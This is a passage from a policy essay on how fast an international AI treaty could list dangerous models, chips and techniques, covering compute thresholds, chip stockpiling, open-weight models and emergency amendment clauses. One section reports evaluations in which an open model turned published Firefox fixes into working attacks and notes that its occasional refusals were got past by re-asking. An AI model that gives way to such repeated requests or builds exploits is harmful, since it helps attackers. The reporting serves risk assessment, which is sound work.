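A list can set a computing threshold instead of naming particular models, as the EU's AI Act does. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and require approval for anything between 10²² and 10²⁴. They describe these numbers as guesses.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations in a few years will be more capable than one trained with that amount today. An unchanged limit would gradually permit more dangerous models.

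Under the draft, a training run above the lower threshold could use only methods on a list of permitted techniques. A new method would stay forbidden until experts added it to that list, whereas a chemical stays legal until experts add it to a list of banned ones. Slow listing would thus hold up useful methods instead of leaving harmful ones legal. A treaty could therefore keep an ordinary, unhurried procedure if its members were willing to put the burden of delay on developers.

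Chips change more slowly than models, and governments can count them. The draft would ban any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

A chip also stays useful after better ones appear. Chinese demand for high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI processors, centred on a type two generations behind the newest, according to BTW Media. If a chip stayed useful for five years, a listing that took seven months to become binding would cover 88% of the dangerous period, while a Stockholm listing would still cover none of it.

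Only a few countries have to act. Three companies dominate the supply of HBM, two of them South Korean and one American, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Both countries were among ten governments that signed a declaration in November 2026 to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, VOA reports. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not among the signatories that VOA names.

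Manufacturers can design around a list of chips, much as drug makers alter a molecule. Nvidia created the H20 to comply with American export controls and sold it in China until the US government restricted it too. An earlier set of rules had limited a chip's computing power per unit of area, and the government had to close a loophole that let designers get round the limit by splitting a chip into smaller parts, according to TechSpot's *Resellers are enabling China to access Nvidia AI chips*.

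### Stockpiling before export controls

A serious disadvantage of targeting chips is that buyers can hoard them. In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia to ship around one million H20 chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. The rush orders were worth more than $12 billion, and Nvidia shipped several billion dollars' worth before the new curbs took effect, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a Nikkei Asia report published by KrASIA.

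TechNode (2025), summarising the same report, wrote that the three firms had "reportedly secured" a million chips, but was unsure whether all had arrived. A source in KrASIA's version said deliveries fell short of the request because the US government announced in April that exports would need a licence.

The size of the orders gives a rough idea of how long the stockpile would last. If $12 billion buys a year's supply, several billion dollars' worth of chips would have postponed any shortage by several months. For a treaty, those months add to the listing lag, because a control on new sales has little effect until buyers use up their stock. A seven-month listing that left buyers with four months' supply would have the same delay as an eleven-month listing that left them with none.

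The companies had begun preparing the year before, when no government had formally proposed anything. The same thing happened with memory chips. *Chinese firms have been stockpiling Samsung's HBM chips for months* (Shaik, 2024) relays a Reuters report that Huawei and Baidu had been buying from Samsung since early that year because they expected American curbs. The United States did later restrict sales of advanced HBM to China. Keeping a nomination secret would therefore not prevent hoarding if buyers can guess what is coming, but publishing one removes the need to guess. Traders rushed to sell some reptiles before CITES bans for the same reason.

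Existing stock is also hard to tell apart from smuggled goods. After the United States widened its chip embargo, ten Chinese organisations bought servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters could not establish whether the sellers had acquired the chips before the rules changed, and Nvidia said the products had been exported and available before the restrictions. Smuggling does happen, and Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of cases, some involving companies whose compliance programmes were supposed to stop such sales.

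An open-weight model is easier to hoard than a chip, because copying it costs almost nothing and it can't sell out. If governments publicly nominated a downloadable model for listing and took seven months to decide, anyone who wanted it would have seven months to save a copy.

### After a model has lost the lead

The claim that control is worthless once a better model appears is the weakest of the five premises. A model's abilities don't decline when a rival beats it on an index. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open model then six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills, on Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

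Capabilities also become cheaper to use as they spread. AISI compared the cost of running two models on tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 a task. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model that came out five months later and performed about as well on the short tasks, cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro, so a capability may do more harm after it has fallen behind the frontier than when it was new.

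The open models also put up little resistance. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

A listing loses far more of its usefulness when a model is copied than when it is overtaken. A late listing can still require companies that run closed models to screen customers or add safeguards, even if those models have dropped to tenth place, but it cannot reach private copies of a downloadable model. Lead tenure, which produces the figure of 48 cycles, is therefore the wrong measure for most controls. The open-weight lag, which is more than twice as long, is a better guide.

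### Cutting the lag

The remaining premise is that governments cannot shorten the procedure. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to be quick to amend. A technical body would run the agreement under an Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China. The body's Director-General could change the training thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research "immediately" if waiting would pose a security risk. Such a change would last thirty days. After that it would need the Council's approval, and either country could veto it.

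The listing lag would therefore be close to zero, but the control would lapse after 30 days if the Council failed to agree. Thirty days is only about 6% of the time a closed model is usually on sale, if GPT-5's 16 months are typical. The clause gives the two governments time to negotiate, but they would still have to agree. China repeatedly blocked one proposed name for the UN sanctions list, which shows how long a member with a veto can hold out.

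The drafters could have chosen the opposite default, under which an emergency change stays in force unless the Council votes to remove it. A single country could then keep a control in force by refusing to vote for its removal. That would protect better against a dangerous capability but make a mistaken rule harder to remove, and two rivals that distrust each other might not sign a treaty with that default.

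The draft sets other short deadlines. A government that receives a complaint about its compliance would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for this, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long. Inspectors would get access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's call. These deadlines would shorten the enforcement delay, E, but not the listing lag. The draft sets no deadline for ordinary changes to its thresholds or to its list of permitted techniques.

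A treaty could also impose a standstill, so that a nomination by itself obliged parties to stop releasing or exporting the item until they had decided whether to list it. The effective lag would be zero however long the review took, and publishing the nomination would no longer encourage hoarding. The draft has a similar provision for training, which lets the technical body order a pause in a training run, or in a whole class of runs, if monitoring finds worrying capabilities. The pause lasts until the body considers the runs safe.

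A government could abuse the process by nominating a rival's best model to keep it off the market for months. If the review took seven months and half of all nominations failed, each nomination would block an average of three and a half months of lawful use, and reviewers would be under pressure to hurry. Drafters could require two sponsors or limit how many nominations a country may file. Scher and colleagues apply a similar limit to inspections, allowing at most twenty a year in any one country.

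Governments can cut the lag, but each method requires them to give up some power over their companies. The thirty-day clause gives that power to a technical official, and a standstill gives some of it to other governments. Whether governments will accept this depends on politics, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### The case against hurrying

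Donald Trump is the most powerful opponent of global rules on AI. He told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). He has argued that international governance could hold his country back in its race with China. His objection would apply to fast and slow treaties alike, so no improvement in procedure would answer it. If the United States never joins, L has no end for the party that matters most.

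To get round this, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests before release and on independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). American developers that wanted those customers would have to comply whether or not the United States had signed any agreement. The plan would do less about models offered as free downloads, since their developers don't necessarily need access to any market.

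Other critics object specifically to haste, as Hallam and colleagues did with emergency drug controls. A hurried ban on open-weight AI models would also restrict their legitimate uses. AISI documents the dangers of these models, but it also notes that organisations can run them without sending data to an outside company, and that some safety research depends on access to their inner workings. Even Scher and colleagues say that bans are usually a poor response to dangerous technologies. They make an exception for superintelligence because they think it could cause human extinction, and they accept that their agreement would sacrifice some beneficial AI.

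A mistaken listing does more harm the longer it takes to undo. The Stockholm exemption for UV-328 in aircraft took 17 months from the vote to legal effect. At that speed, a correction affecting an AI model sold for 16 months would take effect after the model had left the market. A procedure fast enough to list AI capabilities would need an equally fast way to remove them. A thirty-day expiry provides one, but it would also let sound controls lapse.
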